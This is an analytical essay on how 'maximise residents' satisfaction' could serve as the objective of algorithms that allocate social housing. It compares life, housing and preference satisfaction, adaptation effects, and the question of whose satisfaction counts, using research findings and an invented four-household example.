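# Satisfaction as an objective for algorithms that allocate housing and other scarce goods

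## Why "maximise residents' satisfaction" is not yet an instruction

Social housing is rental housing that public bodies and non-profit landlords let below the market rent, to households they select by rule instead of by price. Thirty-nine of the 43 countries that answered the questionnaire for the OECD's *PH4.3. Key Characteristics of Social Rental Housing* (2024) reported having some. Demand usually far exceeds supply. Cardiff has around 9,600 households on its waiting list and about 1,400 homes to let each year, according to Nation.Cymru's *Housing allocation changes considered to prioritise those most in need* (2026). At that rate, the last household on the list would wait nearly seven years even if nobody else joined.

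Somebody therefore has to decide who goes first. Housing Europe's *Ireland's Social Housing Sector in Comparative Perspective* (2026) records that the usual criterion in most European countries is need. Every such decision leaves somebody else worse off. In interviews for *Systems-wide evaluation of homelessness and rough sleeping* (2025), which England's housing ministry (MHCLG) commissioned, council staff said that when they move homeless households up the list, families who have waited a long time and single adults without children stay longer where they are.

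Computers now do part of this work, and a public body might ask one to allocate homes so that residents are as satisfied as possible. Neither a computer nor a conscientious housing officer could carry out this request as it stands, because it does not define satisfaction. The request is still appealing because it puts residents' judgement ahead of officials' and specifies a result, whereas most allocation policies specify a procedure.

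### The parts of an allocation problem

An allocation problem starts with a set of people, too few goods to go round, and eligibility rules that determine who may receive which good. *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Das, 2022) covers goods that society controls and has decided not to allocate through a market, such as donated organs, places in elite public schools and services for homeless people. In social housing, the eligibility rules mostly concern money and residence. The OECD counts 26 countries that set an income threshold and 19 that require citizenship or permanent residence.

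The allocator is whatever decides who gets which good, such as a program, a waiting list or a committee. *Innovations in stock matching and allocations* (Levin, Tually and colleagues, 2023) describes social housing allocation as rationing in five stages. The housing authority defines who is eligible, ranks the eligible applicants by need, manages the waiting list, decides who gets a particular home, and sets the rules for later moves. An algorithm may rank applicants, assign homes, or do both.

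An allocator that optimises needs an objective, which is the quantity it must make as large as possible, and constraints, which are conditions every allocation must meet even if breaking them would raise the objective. Let x(i, j) equal 1 if household i receives home j, and 0 if it does not. An allocation x is a complete set of these values. For each household, the sum of x(i, j) over all homes is at most 1, so no household gets more than one home. For each home, the sum over all households is at most 1, so no home goes to more than one household. If household i is not eligible for home j, x(i, j) is 0. The objective is a function F that gives each allocation a number, and the allocator looks for the allocation that meets the constraints and has the highest F(x).

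Computers routinely do this kind of search once somebody has written down F. "Maximise residents' satisfaction" names F without defining it.

The designer of an allocation system must choose which quantity is the objective and which is a constraint. *Approaches to the Algorithmic Allocation of Public Resources* (Esnaashari, Bright and colleagues, 2023), a review of the field, uses the example of hospital beds in a pandemic. One hospital can take its number of beds as fixed and minimise the time patients wait, while another can fix an acceptable average wait and minimise the number of beds. Managers at both hospitals may care equally about beds and waiting, but once the average wait at the second hospital is acceptable, shortening it further does not improve the objective.

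A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of the one somebody cares about. Das considers it impossible in general to measure a person's welfare, and notes that institutions use proxies instead: quality-adjusted life years in medicine, a disease severity score in liver transplantation, and a vulnerability score in homelessness services. A satisfaction score, here a number from 0 to 10 for how satisfied one person is, is also a proxy, even when that person supplies the number.

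### What housing allocators use now

The OECD surveyed governments on criteria including waiting time, income, disability and the state of an applicant's present home, but not satisfaction. Waiting time is a key criterion in 12 countries, and 21 give priority to people with disabilities. Israel reported a lottery, while the Netherlands reported a waiting list for about 80 per cent of its system and a lottery or a mixture for the rest. Some authorities award points for need. In Edinburgh, homelessness earns more points than damp, according to Inside Housing's *City of Edinburgh Council to review ‘fairness’ of social housing allocation system*. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025) describes how Los Angeles used to rank homeless people by a questionnaire score from 0 to 17.

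"Need" is no clearer than "satisfaction". Levin and colleagues use an older distinction between need that experts define, need that shows up in comparison with other people, need that people express, and need that they feel but may never voice. They argue that housing authorities have in practice settled on a narrow definition based on the most pressing cases, largely because of administrative structures, short supply and political pressure. A satisfaction objective would also have to be narrowed, and there is a case for doing so deliberately.

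A more recent method ranks people by what a statistical model predicts will happen to them. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has ranked homeless people this way since 2020. In 2019, about 800 places came free there for more than 2,000 households that the county had assessed. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026), the model estimates the likelihood of four events in the next 12 months if the person remains unhoused: an inpatient mental health stay, a jail booking, four or more emergency room visits, and another episode of homelessness. The county uses these events as proxies for harm, calling them "indicators of harm", and turns the estimates into a score from 1 to 10. Vacancies go to the person with the highest score on the list, although a member of staff makes the final decision.

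Until a recent update, only the first three events counted. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026) reports what happened when the county added homelessness, gave it half the weight, and gave the other three a sixth each. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking, the old score reached only 0.54 at predicting who would be homeless again, and the new score reaches 0.68. The new score also favours men more than the old one did. Among single applicants with the top score, the share of men rose from 68 to 77 per cent and the share of women fell from 30 to 23. Among high-scoring families, the male share rose from 17 to 29 per cent.

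The county thinks the likely cause is that men in this group run a higher risk of further homelessness (38 per cent over a year, against 26 per cent for women). It retrained the model on newer data at the same time, so the added event may not explain the whole shift. The county also concludes that the update does not substantially change who gets housing. That seems to understate the effect, since women lost nearly a quarter of their share of the top scores for single people. Moving from predicted harm to satisfaction would be a much larger change than this update, which only refined the county's existing objective.

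Methods can also be combined. The US county whose data appear in *Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization* (2026) sorts people into priority queues by their predicted risk of homelessness, then houses the people in each queue in order of arrival. Elsewhere the main appeal of software is speed. Jessel, in *The London borough using AI to solve temporary accommodation allocations*, reports on a prototype in Newham, where around 7,000 residents live in temporary accommodation. The council's head of AI told her that work which took caseworkers over three hours now takes under three seconds. This saves a strained council a lot of time, but it isn't evidence of whether a family got the right home.

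### Objectives in the research literature

Esnaashari and colleagues give the best picture of how varied the objectives of such systems have been. They searched for papers from 2020 to 2023 on algorithms that allocate public resources to individuals, screened 1,070 of them and kept 75. They list nine objectives. Five concern the people in line: the best outcome after allocation, priority for the most vulnerable, the greatest benefit from the resource, the shortest average wait, and the priorities that emerge when researchers ask people whom they would put first. The other four concern the resource and those who run it: the lowest cost, the fullest use, the shortest operating time, and the satisfaction of doctors, who provide the service. Satisfaction appears nowhere else on the list.

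Das distinguishes vulnerability, outcome and benefit by supposing that a single number, w, captures each person's welfare. An allocator that prioritises vulnerability favours people whose w is lowest before the allocation, as transplant systems do when they put the sickest patients first. One that prioritises outcome favours people whose w will be highest afterwards, as a selective school does when it admits children who would have excelled anyway. One that prioritises benefit favours people whose w will rise most, as battlefield medics do when they pass over both the soldiers who will recover unaided and those whom nobody can save. If w stands for satisfaction, an official could defend any of the three in good faith as "maximising satisfaction".

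Das does not think any of the three is right everywhere. He observes that transplanting organs earlier, into less sick patients, might produce better results overall, but that passing over the sickest makes everyone feel that society could abandon them too.

Researchers seldom argue for the objective they pick. Only 32 per cent of the papers in the review by Esnaashari and colleagues supported it with an ethical reason, a guideline or expert preferences, and three papers out of 75 checked for bias. Among papers that gave figures, waiting times improved by 49 per cent on average and survival by 20 per cent. But papers that framed allocation as an optimisation problem usually judged success by the quantity they had optimised. Such results are evidence that algorithms can improve a chosen measure, but not that the measure was the right one to choose.

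Healthcare papers made up 71 per cent of the review, and the search terms included homelessness and welfare but not housing. The absence of residents' satisfaction from the list is therefore weak evidence about what housing researchers have tried.

### Four households and two homes

An invented example shows the difficulty, and the following sections reuse it. Two homes are vacant. H1 is a small, accessible ground-floor flat, and H2 is a large upper-floor flat. Four households want a home, and each can have at most one. The numbers are life satisfaction scores, which are people's own ratings of their life as a whole from 0 to 10.

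| Household | Present situation | Score in present home | Score in H1 | Score in H2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | In a shelter | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| B | An overcrowded family | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| C | Comfortable in a shared flat | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| D | A wheelchair user in a flat without a lift | 2 | 4 | 2 |

There are twelve ways to fill both homes. On one reading of "maximise residents' satisfaction", the homes go to A and B, on another to A and D, and on a third to B and C, although C is already comfortable. All three results come from the same table, without arithmetical error. The calculations are in later sections.

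### What the phrase leaves open

Das asks four questions about any system of this kind: how to define good outcomes, how to predict them for different people, how to optimise within the bounds of fairness, and what incentives the system creates. Satisfaction needs a more detailed list, mainly because the question about defining outcomes splits into several. The sections take the seven questions below in order. Two sections on failure come before the last question, covering what an allocator does with an incomplete objective and how people game the measure.

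1. What kind of satisfaction? The table uses life satisfaction. An allocator could instead use housing satisfaction, a person's own rating of their home and its surroundings, or preference satisfaction, which is how far people get what they ranked or chose highest, whatever they feel afterwards.
2. Whose satisfaction? "Residents" might mean the people who end up living in H1 and H2, or all four households, or the neighbours as well. B is a whole family, and the table gives it a single number.
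3. Measured how, and when? People can answer a survey question or reveal something by the homes they choose. A score from the first month after a move may also differ from one two years later.
4. Compared how? D's 2 is lower than A's 3, but that makes D the worse off only if both use the scale in the same way.
5. With what predicted gain? The gain is a person's satisfaction with the good minus what it would have been without it. The allocator has to act before anybody moves, so the figures for H1 and H2 are forecasts, and nobody will ever observe more than one of the three possible outcomes for a household at a given time.
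6. Combined by what formula? Adding up the scores is one option, and attending first to whoever has the lowest score is another.
7. Within what limits? A council may refuse to offer D an upper-floor flat, or to leave A in a shelter, whatever the refusal costs in points.

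## Choosing which kind of satisfaction to pursue

A tenant can be satisfied with her life, her flat, getting the flat she asked for, how her afternoon is going, or the way the council handled her application. She can be satisfied with some of these and unhappy about the rest. An algorithm designed to raise one kind of satisfaction will often house different people from one designed to raise another, so a public body has to choose which kind to pursue.

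Philosophy can partly guide this choice. In *Happiness and Well-Being*, Heathwood describes the central question about well-being as which things in themselves ultimately benefit or harm a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on happiness separates this from the psychological question of which state of mind "happiness" is. Typical answers to the psychological question are life satisfaction, pleasure and a positive emotional condition. Someone can settle that question and still doubt that the state is worth much, so a council that decides to maximise life satisfaction should explain to its residents why it is worth maximising, as well as define it.

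### Five things a resident could report

Life satisfaction covers health, money, family and work as well as the home. In the 1990s the philosopher L. W. Sumner argued that a person's life goes well for her if she is satisfied with it, provided that she knows the relevant facts and judges by standards that are really her own. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) instead connects life satisfaction to desire theories, which hold that people's lives go well in so far as they get what they want. Some versions count only desires about one's life as a whole. These can explain why addiction is bad for an addict who always gets his drug, since he also wants not to lead an addict's life. Life satisfaction might then be an ongoing overall measure of how well a person's whole-life desires are being met.

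Dan Haybron's *Life satisfaction, ethical reflection, and the science of happiness* argues that life satisfaction matters less than most people believe, partly because ethical norms properly govern it. For instance, a woman who thinks gratitude is a virtue may rate her life at 8, while a neighbour who despises complacency would rate the same circumstances at 5, and neither is making a mistake. If Haybron is right, a low score is weaker evidence of a bad life than it seems.

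An allocator with this objective favours people whose overall satisfaction with life depends heavily on their home. It passes over a widower in a damp flat if grief lowers his score more than the damp does.

With housing satisfaction as the objective, the widower would probably get his dry flat. He can report on his rooms, his stairs and his street without weighing up the rest of his life. The measure's appeal is practical, since the home is what a housing body can change. Hardly anyone thinks that well-being consists in being pleased with one's home. Governments already use housing satisfaction to judge landlords. Clark and Diaz-Serrano (2022), in *Do Individuals Adapt to All Types of Housing Transitions?*, mention an index that the US housing department uses to rate local housing authorities, in which residents' housing satisfaction accounts for 10 of the 100 points. The drawback is that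 an allocator would treat two people with equally bad flats the same, even if one had an otherwise splendid life and the other a wretched one.

Preference satisfaction means getting what one prefers, not feeling satisfied, and what people can truthfully report is a ranking. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that preferences are good evidence of what makes a life go well, so long as people are well informed and choosing for their own benefit, but that satisfying those preferences is not itself what makes a life go well.

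Preferences about housing often fail the condition of being informed. In a study of home buyers publicised by Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, Reto Odermatt found that people overestimate how much owning a home will add to their life satisfaction in the medium term. The error was concentrated among those who care most about money and success. Clark and Diaz-Serrano also point to work on "mis-wanting", which suggests that people underestimate how much they will get used to a bigger home and overestimate how much they will get used to a longer commute. An allocator that follows people's rankings would therefore give some tenants large, distant homes that they come to regret.

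Rankings also don't show how much anyone cares. Suppose the four households in the invented example rank the homes in the order of their scores. A and D then want H1 most, B wants H2, and C likes both equally. Five of the twelve ways to fill the homes give two households a first choice, but three of those five give a home to C, who is already comfortable.

Researchers measure momentary feeling by asking people how they feel right now, perhaps several times a day. Hedonists, who hold that well-being consists in pleasure and the absence of pain, have the most reason to want this measure. A home would score well if it made ordinary hours more pleasant, so the algorithm would give more weight to noise, cold and commutes than to things that a person values on reflection but seldom feels, such as a secure tenancy.

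People can also report whether officials listened to them, explained the decision and applied the same rule to everyone. The case for caring about this rests more on respect and fair treatment than on any theory of well-being. Satisfaction with the procedure depends very little on who gets the homes. Every household on a waiting list could in principle be content with it, including the large majority who will get nothing this year. An allocator could raise the score with clearer letters, or merely more flattering ones, and still leave A in the shelter. A council has good reason to measure this kind of satisfaction, but maximising it would be a mistake.

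### What a move does to housing satisfaction and life satisfaction

For most councils, the practical choice is between life satisfaction and housing satisfaction, because surveys already measure both. The two change very differently when people move.

Nakazato, Schimmack and Oishi used a German survey to study people who moved to a better home. *The Half-Life of Happiness* (Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga, 2015) reports that these movers were still more satisfied with their housing five years later, but their life satisfaction did not rise. Clark and Diaz-Serrano used a longer run of the same survey, with around 300,000 observations of 42,000 people between 1984 and 2015. Respondents rated their life and their home from 0 to 10 every year, so the researchers could compare each person's ratings over time. They also held income, employment, marital status and number of children constant.

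For all kinds of housing change combined, housing satisfaction was 1.06 points higher in the year of the change than it had been five or more years earlier. Five or more years after the change, it was still 0.72 points above that earlier level. Life satisfaction changed much less. Its clearest lasting rise, 0.2 to 0.3 points, was among renters who bought a home and moved into it.

Social housing applicants have more in common with renters who moved to another rented home. After three years, these renters had lost about a third of their initial rise in housing satisfaction, and their small rise in life satisfaction was no longer distinguishable from zero. An earlier analysis by Wolbring found that renters' housing satisfaction returned fully to its previous level, but only when he did not account for other life events. Among owners who became renters, housing satisfaction was 0.135 points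 lower in the first year and 0.6 points lower after five years.

*The relationship between size of living space and subjective well-being* found a similar split among people who moved to get more room. Their housing satisfaction rose in the year of the move, then slipped a little and levelled out, but their subjective well-being did not improve.

Clark and Diaz-Serrano offer two explanations for the gap. Housing may be a fairly small part of life satisfaction, or something else may get worse as the home gets better. An allocator's choice of objective depends on which is true. If a higher rent or a longer journey cancels the benefit of the new home, life satisfaction is the better objective, because it includes drawbacks that a question about the home leaves out. If housing is simply a small part of life satisfaction, an allocator using that objective will struggle to detect the effect of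 a new home, which a divorce or a new job will easily outweigh.

The German moves were between owned and rented homes, which is very different from leaving a shelter. The results are a reason not to expect an average applicant to gain the three or four points that A and B gain in the invented table, but they provide little evidence about applicants who start with almost nothing.

### The TECHO experiment

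The best evidence about such people comes from Latin America. TECHO, a charity that builds basic prefabricated houses in slums, let researchers study its programme in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay. The houses measured 18 square metres and had insulated walls, a tin roof and a raised floor, but no bathroom, kitchen or running water. Each cost under 1,000 dollars, and the family paid a tenth of that. Most families had previously lived in homes with dirt floors and walls of cardboard, tin or plastic.

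TECHO could not build for everybody, so a lottery within each settlement decided which eligible households would get an offer. Of the 2,373 households sampled in 74 settlements, 57 per cent won an offer. Over 85 per cent of the winners accepted, and the rest could not afford their share. Separate survey firms interviewed the households without mentioning TECHO, which should have reduced the temptation to sound grateful. They asked how satisfied people were with their floor, walls, roof and protection from rain, and with their quality of life. Beforehand, only 27 per cent were satisfied or very satisfied with their quality of life.

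About sixteen months after construction, the share of households satisfied with their quality of life was about 40 per cent higher among those offered a house than among those that lost the lottery. On the four questions about the house, satisfaction was 54 to 97 per cent higher. In settlements where TECHO had built the houses about eight months before that, the gain in satisfaction with life was 60 per cent smaller and the gains in satisfaction with the house were 41 to 55 per cent smaller, though winners were still more satisfied than losers. Galiani and colleagues conclude that people partly adapted.

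The 60 per cent loss comes from comparing settlements that TECHO had reached at different times, using one follow-up survey in each country, not from interviewing the same households at sixteen months and again at twenty-four. TECHO did not choose the order of settlements by lottery, although the two groups looked similar at the outset. In El Salvador, so many households that had lost the draw for a house gave no answer about quality of life that the researchers filled in 84 missing answers as "satisfied". Without that step the loss is 63 per cent, so it barely changes the result. The researchers also checked two other explanations for the loss and found that neither the houses nor the families' incomes had deteriorated.

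It is much less certain how far the decline goes. In the published version of the paper, Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga (2018) fit a model in which the effect decays by 20 per cent a month, and forecast that it will have vanished after 28 months, an extrapolation beyond the average exposure of either group. But the 2015 version cites evidence that gains in subjective well-being were still large after 10 to 15 years in Moving to Opportunity, a US programme that helped poor families move to less poor neighbourhoods.

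Adaptation of this kind can change who should get a home only if households adapt at different rates. If every household's gain shrinks by 60 per cent, the combined gain from housing A and B falls from 8 points to 3.2, which is still the largest available. But suppose A's gain from H1 fades from 4 points to 1.6, while D's gain of 2 lasts because D needs the step-free entrance every day. An allocator that looks two years ahead would then give H1 to D.

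Fading satisfaction is also a doubtful reason to score a home lower. The TECHO roofs kept out the rain as well in the second year as in the first, but the families had presumably stopped thinking about rain. Foye (2020), in *Ethically-speaking, what is the most reasonable way of evaluating housing outcomes?*, quotes the housing scholar Peter King's view that housing "works best when we do not notice our need of it". On that view, an allocator that optimizes for lasting satisfaction would undervalue homes that work so well that residents stop noticing them.

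### Getting used to too little

People adapt to bad housing as well. An adaptive preference is a preference or contentment that someone forms by lowering their hopes to match what is available. The political theorist Jon Elster illustrated it with the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum used the idea to argue against judging how people fare by how content they are. Someone who has lived with deprivation for years may stop hoping for what she cannot get, and will then report few problems in a survey of contentment. This objection is especially serious for an allocator, because the people most likely to have lowered their hopes are the people it should identify.

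*Aspiration Adaptation in Resource-Constrained Environments* (Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga, 2018) provides some evidence from the TECHO settlements that hopes do shrink. At the outset, only about 10 per cent of household heads aspired to improve their housing. Sixteen months after their neighbours' new houses were built, the lottery's losers were 56 per cent more likely than the winners to have this aspiration. In settlements where the houses had stood for eight months longer, the difference was gone. The losers there had not improved their homes or become richer, so they had apparently given up hope of better housing. People can stop hoping for a better house, though, without becoming content with the one they have. The losers' reported satisfaction never fell below its starting level, but the study was not designed to show whether lowered hopes had kept it from falling.

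Foye gives examples closer to social housing. Among 329 English households whose homes failed the national space standard in 2008, almost half rated the size of their living space as very good or fairly good. He also quotes a formerly homeless older man whose landlord offered him a five-year tenancy when the norm was a tenancy for life. The man told researchers he had hardly thought about it because he was "so grateful to have a roof over my head".

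Household A could easily be in that man's position. In the original table A rates life in the shelter at 3. Suppose that A has been there for two years, has grown used to it, and now answers 6. Nothing about the shelter has changed, and neither has any other score. These are the totals for all four households under two of the twelve allocations:

| Allocation | Total if A answers 3 | Total if A answers 6 |
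|---|---|---|
| H1 to A, H2 to B | 24 | 24 |
| H1 to D, H2 to B | 22 | 25 |

When A answers 3, the first allocation has the highest total of all twelve. At 5, the first and second allocations tie. When A answers 6, the second has the highest total, and A loses the home. The arithmetic is correct in both columns, but a council that published the total every year as a measure of its success would report a rise from 24 to 25, although the only change was that A had resigned itself to the shelter and so stayed there.

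Officials could remedy this by overruling A and restoring the 3, but they would be claiming to know A's life better than A does, and they may be wrong. Perhaps A has made friends at the shelter or found a good support worker, in which case the 6 is accurate. Foye argues strongly for the adaptive-preference objection but is just as worried about this mistake. He cites the ethnographer Ellen Pader, who interviewed an American lawyer about cases where the authorities wanted to take children from their families. In one, a 24-year-old social worker was outraged that a grandmother slept in the same room as her grandchild. A Mexican woman in Los Angeles told Pader that sharing rooms taught children to think of others, and that Americans living alone must be lonely.

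Both worries apply to the figure about living space. Some of the households who were happy in homes below the standard may have lowered their expectations, and others may have liked living close together. Both groups give the same survey answer, and no formula applied to the scores can separate them, because they differ in how they came to hold their view, and the survey had no question about that.

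The charge of paternalism is much stronger against some uses of a correction than against others. The social worker wanted to overrule a family in order to take something away from it. A council that treats A's 6 as a 3 does so to offer A a flat. A can turn the flat down, so the council imposes nothing, and it learns something if A refuses. D's complaint is harder to answer, because D loses H1 when officials treat A's need as more urgent than A's answer suggested but take D's answer at face value. Any rule for correcting scores for adaptation therefore needs to cover every applicant, including D, who may also have adapted after years in a flat that a wheelchair user can barely leave.

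A gentler approach is to improve the conditions under which people answer. Sumner's requirement that satisfaction be informed supports this. Foye describes how the charity Local Trust takes residents to see well-designed places used by people like them before asking what they value. Similarly, a council could show A the flat before asking about the shelter. This takes staff time and might raise hopes the council can't meet, but it helps A correct their own view instead of substituting the council's.

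### Foye's case for housing capabilities

Foye thinks the problem with satisfaction is part of a wider failure in how researchers and governments measure housing outcomes. He sorts their measures into three groups and argues that each fails on ethical grounds.

The verdict on one UK housing programme depended on the choice of measure. Between 2002 and 2011, the government spent 2.2 billion pounds and demolished 10,000 houses to revive failing housing markets in the north of England. It judged the programme mainly by house prices and vacancy rates, which arguably improved. But higher prices hurt renters and people hoping to buy, and owners who lost their homes to demolition faced an average shortfall of 35,000 pounds between their compensation and the cost of a suitable replacement.

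Economic measures such as prices, rents and affordability ratios rest on the idea that a thing is worth what people will pay for it. Foye grants that these measures respect people's choices, and that money can usually be exchanged for other goods. However, if people would pay 1,000 pounds a year for an extra six months of life and the same for a spare room, the two count as equally valuable, even though society may have good reason to put the extra life first. People also differ in what they can do with money. Someone with a severe physical disability may need a far more expensive home than someone without such a disability to reach the same well-being.

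Subjective measures, including both kinds of satisfaction score, do better in one respect, because people value happiness for itself and money only for what it brings. Foye raises two objections to them. First, some policies are wrong regardless of their effect on satisfaction. Most people would condemn a racist allocation policy even if it made residents happier on the whole. Second, because of adaptation, scoring people by their own satisfaction unfairly privileges those with high expectations over those with low ones.

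"Objective" measures, such as rooms per person or the UK's Decent Homes Standard, assess everyone on the same scale, so low expectations do not distort them. But they let an evaluator's idea of a good home override the resident's, as happened with the grandmother.

Foye argues that all three families rest on the same mistaken assumption, that some expert has found a standpoint from which every rational person would agree on what counts. Following Sen and the philosopher Hilary Putnam, he denies that anyone has such a standpoint, but he also denies that values are mere taste. He holds that a value judgement becomes trustworthy by surviving informed criticism from people in many different positions.

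Foye's alternative is to evaluate housing by people's capabilities, a term from Sen and Nussbaum. He defines housing capabilities as the effective freedoms people have, at home and in their neighbourhood, "to do and feel the things they have reason to value". The opportunity counts whether or not anyone uses it. An adolescent who shares a bedroom because the family has no other room therefore lacks a freedom that one who shares by choice has. The freedom also has to be effective, so a tenant who took a room without windows because she could afford nothing else did not have it. Unlike satisfaction scores, the approach can count living near a mother with dementia as a good outcome for someone who wants to do so, even if neither of them will be happier or richer for it.

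Foye thinks residents themselves should draw up the list of capabilities by deliberating. They would explain their priorities to people who disagree, hear from experts, and change their minds when they find reason to. The closest thing he knows of to a finished example is the Living Home Standard, which the housing charity Shelter published in 2016 after asking the public to agree on what an acceptable home requires. About 58 per cent of UK homes met the standard.

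The argument is strongest on expectations, because they make the satisfaction score itself faulty, and adjustments outside the score cannot fix that. The point about racism proves only that satisfaction cannot be the sole consideration, since a council can forbid discrimination and still maximise satisfaction among the allocations that remain.

Deliberation has some of the same problems that Foye wants it to solve. People who have lowered their hopes may ask for too little when they deliberate, and a majority can ignore a minority's needs. Foye recognizes this danger and would let the state intervene for minorities whom others have unreasonably excluded. But the state then needs its own view of what nobody should lack. Foye notes that Sen, who does not endorse Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities, has implicitly treated health, nourishment and education as things no person can reasonably be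 denied. This is a short objective list that comes from a philosopher rather than from residents.

### Whether an optimiser can pursue capabilities

Foye writes about evaluating outcomes afterwards, and a measure can be good enough for that without being good enough for choosing outcomes beforehand. Formally, though, an allocator can take capabilities as its objective. Let c(k, i, j) equal 1 if household i could exercise capability k while living in home j, and 0 otherwise. Let w(k) be the weight residents have agreed for that capability. The objective is the sum of w(k) × c(k, i, j) over all households and capabilities, where j is the home household i has after the allocation. A computer can maximise this as easily as a total of satisfaction scores.

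The four households can be scored on three capabilities: coming and going without help, having enough space, and staying without having to move on. If each capability has a weight of 1, a household can score from 0 to 3.

| Household | Present home | H1 | H2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (shelter) | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| B (overcrowded family) | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| C (comfortable) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D (wheelchair user, no lift) | 2 | 3 | 2 |

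A now gets a home whether A answers 3 or 6, because nobody's answer enters the calculation. Two allocations tie for the highest total, 11: one gives H1 to A and H2 to B, and the other gives H1 to D and H2 to A. To choose between them, the council has to decide whether a family's need for space matters more than a wheelchair user's need to leave the building. Doubling the weight on coming and going gives the other home to D, and doubling the weight on space gives it to B. When satisfaction scores are used, each household does its own weighing, so this judgement is hidden. Somebody still has to set the weights in a capability index, but residents can see them and argue about them.

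The table is also difficult to fill in, though some entries are easier than others. An officer can measure whether D's wheelchair fits through the door of H1. It is much harder to find out whether a tenant could have had more space if she had wanted it, because that depends on options she never took up. Foye reports that researchers who try to measure capabilities on a large scale often end up measuring what people actually do. An allocator has an advantage here because it knows which homes are on offer and can check what each would make possible. But it cannot check in the same way whether a home would provide what people value most, such as feeling secure or being able to be themselves. Foye admits that these are hard to break down into freedoms, which is why his definition includes what people are able to feel. Only residents can report on that, and their reports may again reflect adaptation.

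This suggests that officials should check access, space and security of tenure directly rather than infer them from how contented an applicant sounds. For other aspects of a home, housing satisfaction is a better guide than life satisfaction when the council is choosing between homes, because it responds more to the home and the change lasts longer after a move. The council would still need to track life satisfaction to detect problems that a move causes outside the home.

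Foye accepts compromises of this sort, allowing evaluators to use satisfaction, overcrowding or prices as proxies for capabilities, provided they remember that the capability is what matters and that people have good reason to value some freedoms that make them no happier. An official can bear this caveat in mind when reading an evaluation, but if a program maximises the proxy, the council has to write the caveat into the objective or the constraints before the program runs.

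## Deciding whose satisfaction counts

"Residents" can mean the people who move into the vacant homes, everyone on the waiting list, the landlord's existing tenants, the neighbours, the taxpayers, or people who will apply in later years. An allocator cannot calculate total or mean satisfaction until somebody decides which of these groups to count, and the satisfaction of anyone left out does not affect the result.

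Deciding whose satisfaction counts is a value judgement. Foye gives the example of priority for "local people" in social housing. Such a priority depends on the standpoint of whoever makes the rule, because it defines the favoured group by contrast with outsiders.

### The average among people who get a home

New tenants are the easiest people to survey, because the landlord knows where they live. In Cardiff, a survey of everyone housed in a year would miss about 85 per cent of the households now on the list.

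Suppose the council in the four-household example tells its allocator to maximise the mean life satisfaction of the people it houses. The table compares three of the twelve ways to fill both homes.

| Allocation | Mean of the two housed | Mean of all four |
|---|---|---|
| H1 to C, H2 to B | 8.0 | 5.25 |
| H1 to A, H2 to B | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| H1 to D, H2 to B | 6.0 | 5.5 |

The allocator gives H1 to C and H2 to B because this produces the highest mean final score of the twelve possible allocations, 8.0. C was already comfortable and gains only one point, and the mean excludes A and D, who stay where they are. In Das's terms, a mean of final scores prioritises outcome, not benefit.

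The same objective can leave homes empty. If B lives in H2 and H1 is vacant, the mean satisfaction among the housed is 8.0. Renting H1 to A would lower the mean to 7.5, so if A were the only candidate, the allocator would leave H1 vacant, even though A would gain four points by moving in and no one would lose any.

Average satisfaction can rise even when nobody's life has changed. Suppose A lives in H1 and answers 7, B lives in H2 and answers 8, and C and D are still waiting and answer 7 and 2. The mean is 7.5 among tenants and 4.5 among those waiting. The council then reclassifies H1 as temporary accommodation, so A counts as waiting, despite not having moved and still answering 7. The tenants' mean rises to 8.0 and the waiting households' mean to 5.3, because A's 7 was below the tenants' mean and above the waiting households' mean. Statisticians call this the Will Rogers phenomenon, after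 a joke that people who left Oklahoma for California raised the average intelligence of both states.

The problem remains even if the council surveys the whole waiting list, because the council also controls who is on it. If A and B have the homes and the council strikes D off, mean satisfaction rises from 6.0 to 7.3. A council could therefore tighten its eligibility rules and then report higher satisfaction among its applicants.

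The remedy is to decide who counts before the allocator runs, for example everyone on the list on 1 January, and to include all of their satisfaction scores whatever happens to them. Mean and total satisfaction then rank allocations in the same order, because the mean is the total divided by a constant.

A council that can afford to survey only the people it houses could also add up gains in satisfaction instead of averaging final scores. A and B would gain 8 points between them, while C and B would gain 5. Households that get nothing gain zero, so leaving them out doesn't change the total. This works only if each household's satisfaction depends solely on its own home, which is true in the invented table but often false on a real street.

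### Tenants, taxpayers and later applicants

Counting existing tenants' satisfaction makes transfers more attractive. If C's shared flat belongs to the council, giving H1 to C also frees a room. If C gains one point from the move and a newcomer gains four from the room, the total is five points, compared with the four A would gain from H1. If only existing tenants count, the allocator will use every good vacancy for a transfer and offer newcomers only what no tenant wants.

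Taxpayers pay for the homes, so they have a claim to be heard, but simply adding up everyone's satisfaction gives them far too much influence. If 50,000 taxpayers were each 0.001 points less satisfied under one allocation than under another, the loss would be 50 points, over six times what A and B gain together. No survey could detect a difference of 0.001, so the result would depend on a guess. A budget constraint protects taxpayers better, because nobody has to estimate how they feel about each letting.

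People who will apply later cannot answer a survey yet, but today's lettings decide which homes will be left for them. Suppose a wheelchair user, E, is expected to apply next month and would gain six points from H1. An allocator that counts only people on today's list gives the flat to A. If it also counts E, it keeps the flat empty for a month while A stays in the shelter, and that wait helps nobody if E never applies. If the council counts all future applicants, the allocator may never let the flat, because someone who would gain more might always apply later. The council therefore needs a cut-off date and an estimate of how many such applicants usually arrive before it.

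### Neighbours who object

Neighbours are harder to leave out, because a new household next door can affect their daily lives. But some of them may be dissatisfied simply because the newcomer used to be homeless.

Suppose 12 households live around H1 and each would report 0.2 points less satisfaction if A moved in from the shelter. Counting their satisfaction takes 2.4 points off any allocation that gives H1 to A. The best of these allocations falls from 24, the total for the four households, to 21.6. Giving H1 to D and H2 to B has a total of 22, so A loses the flat because of the neighbours' mild dislike.

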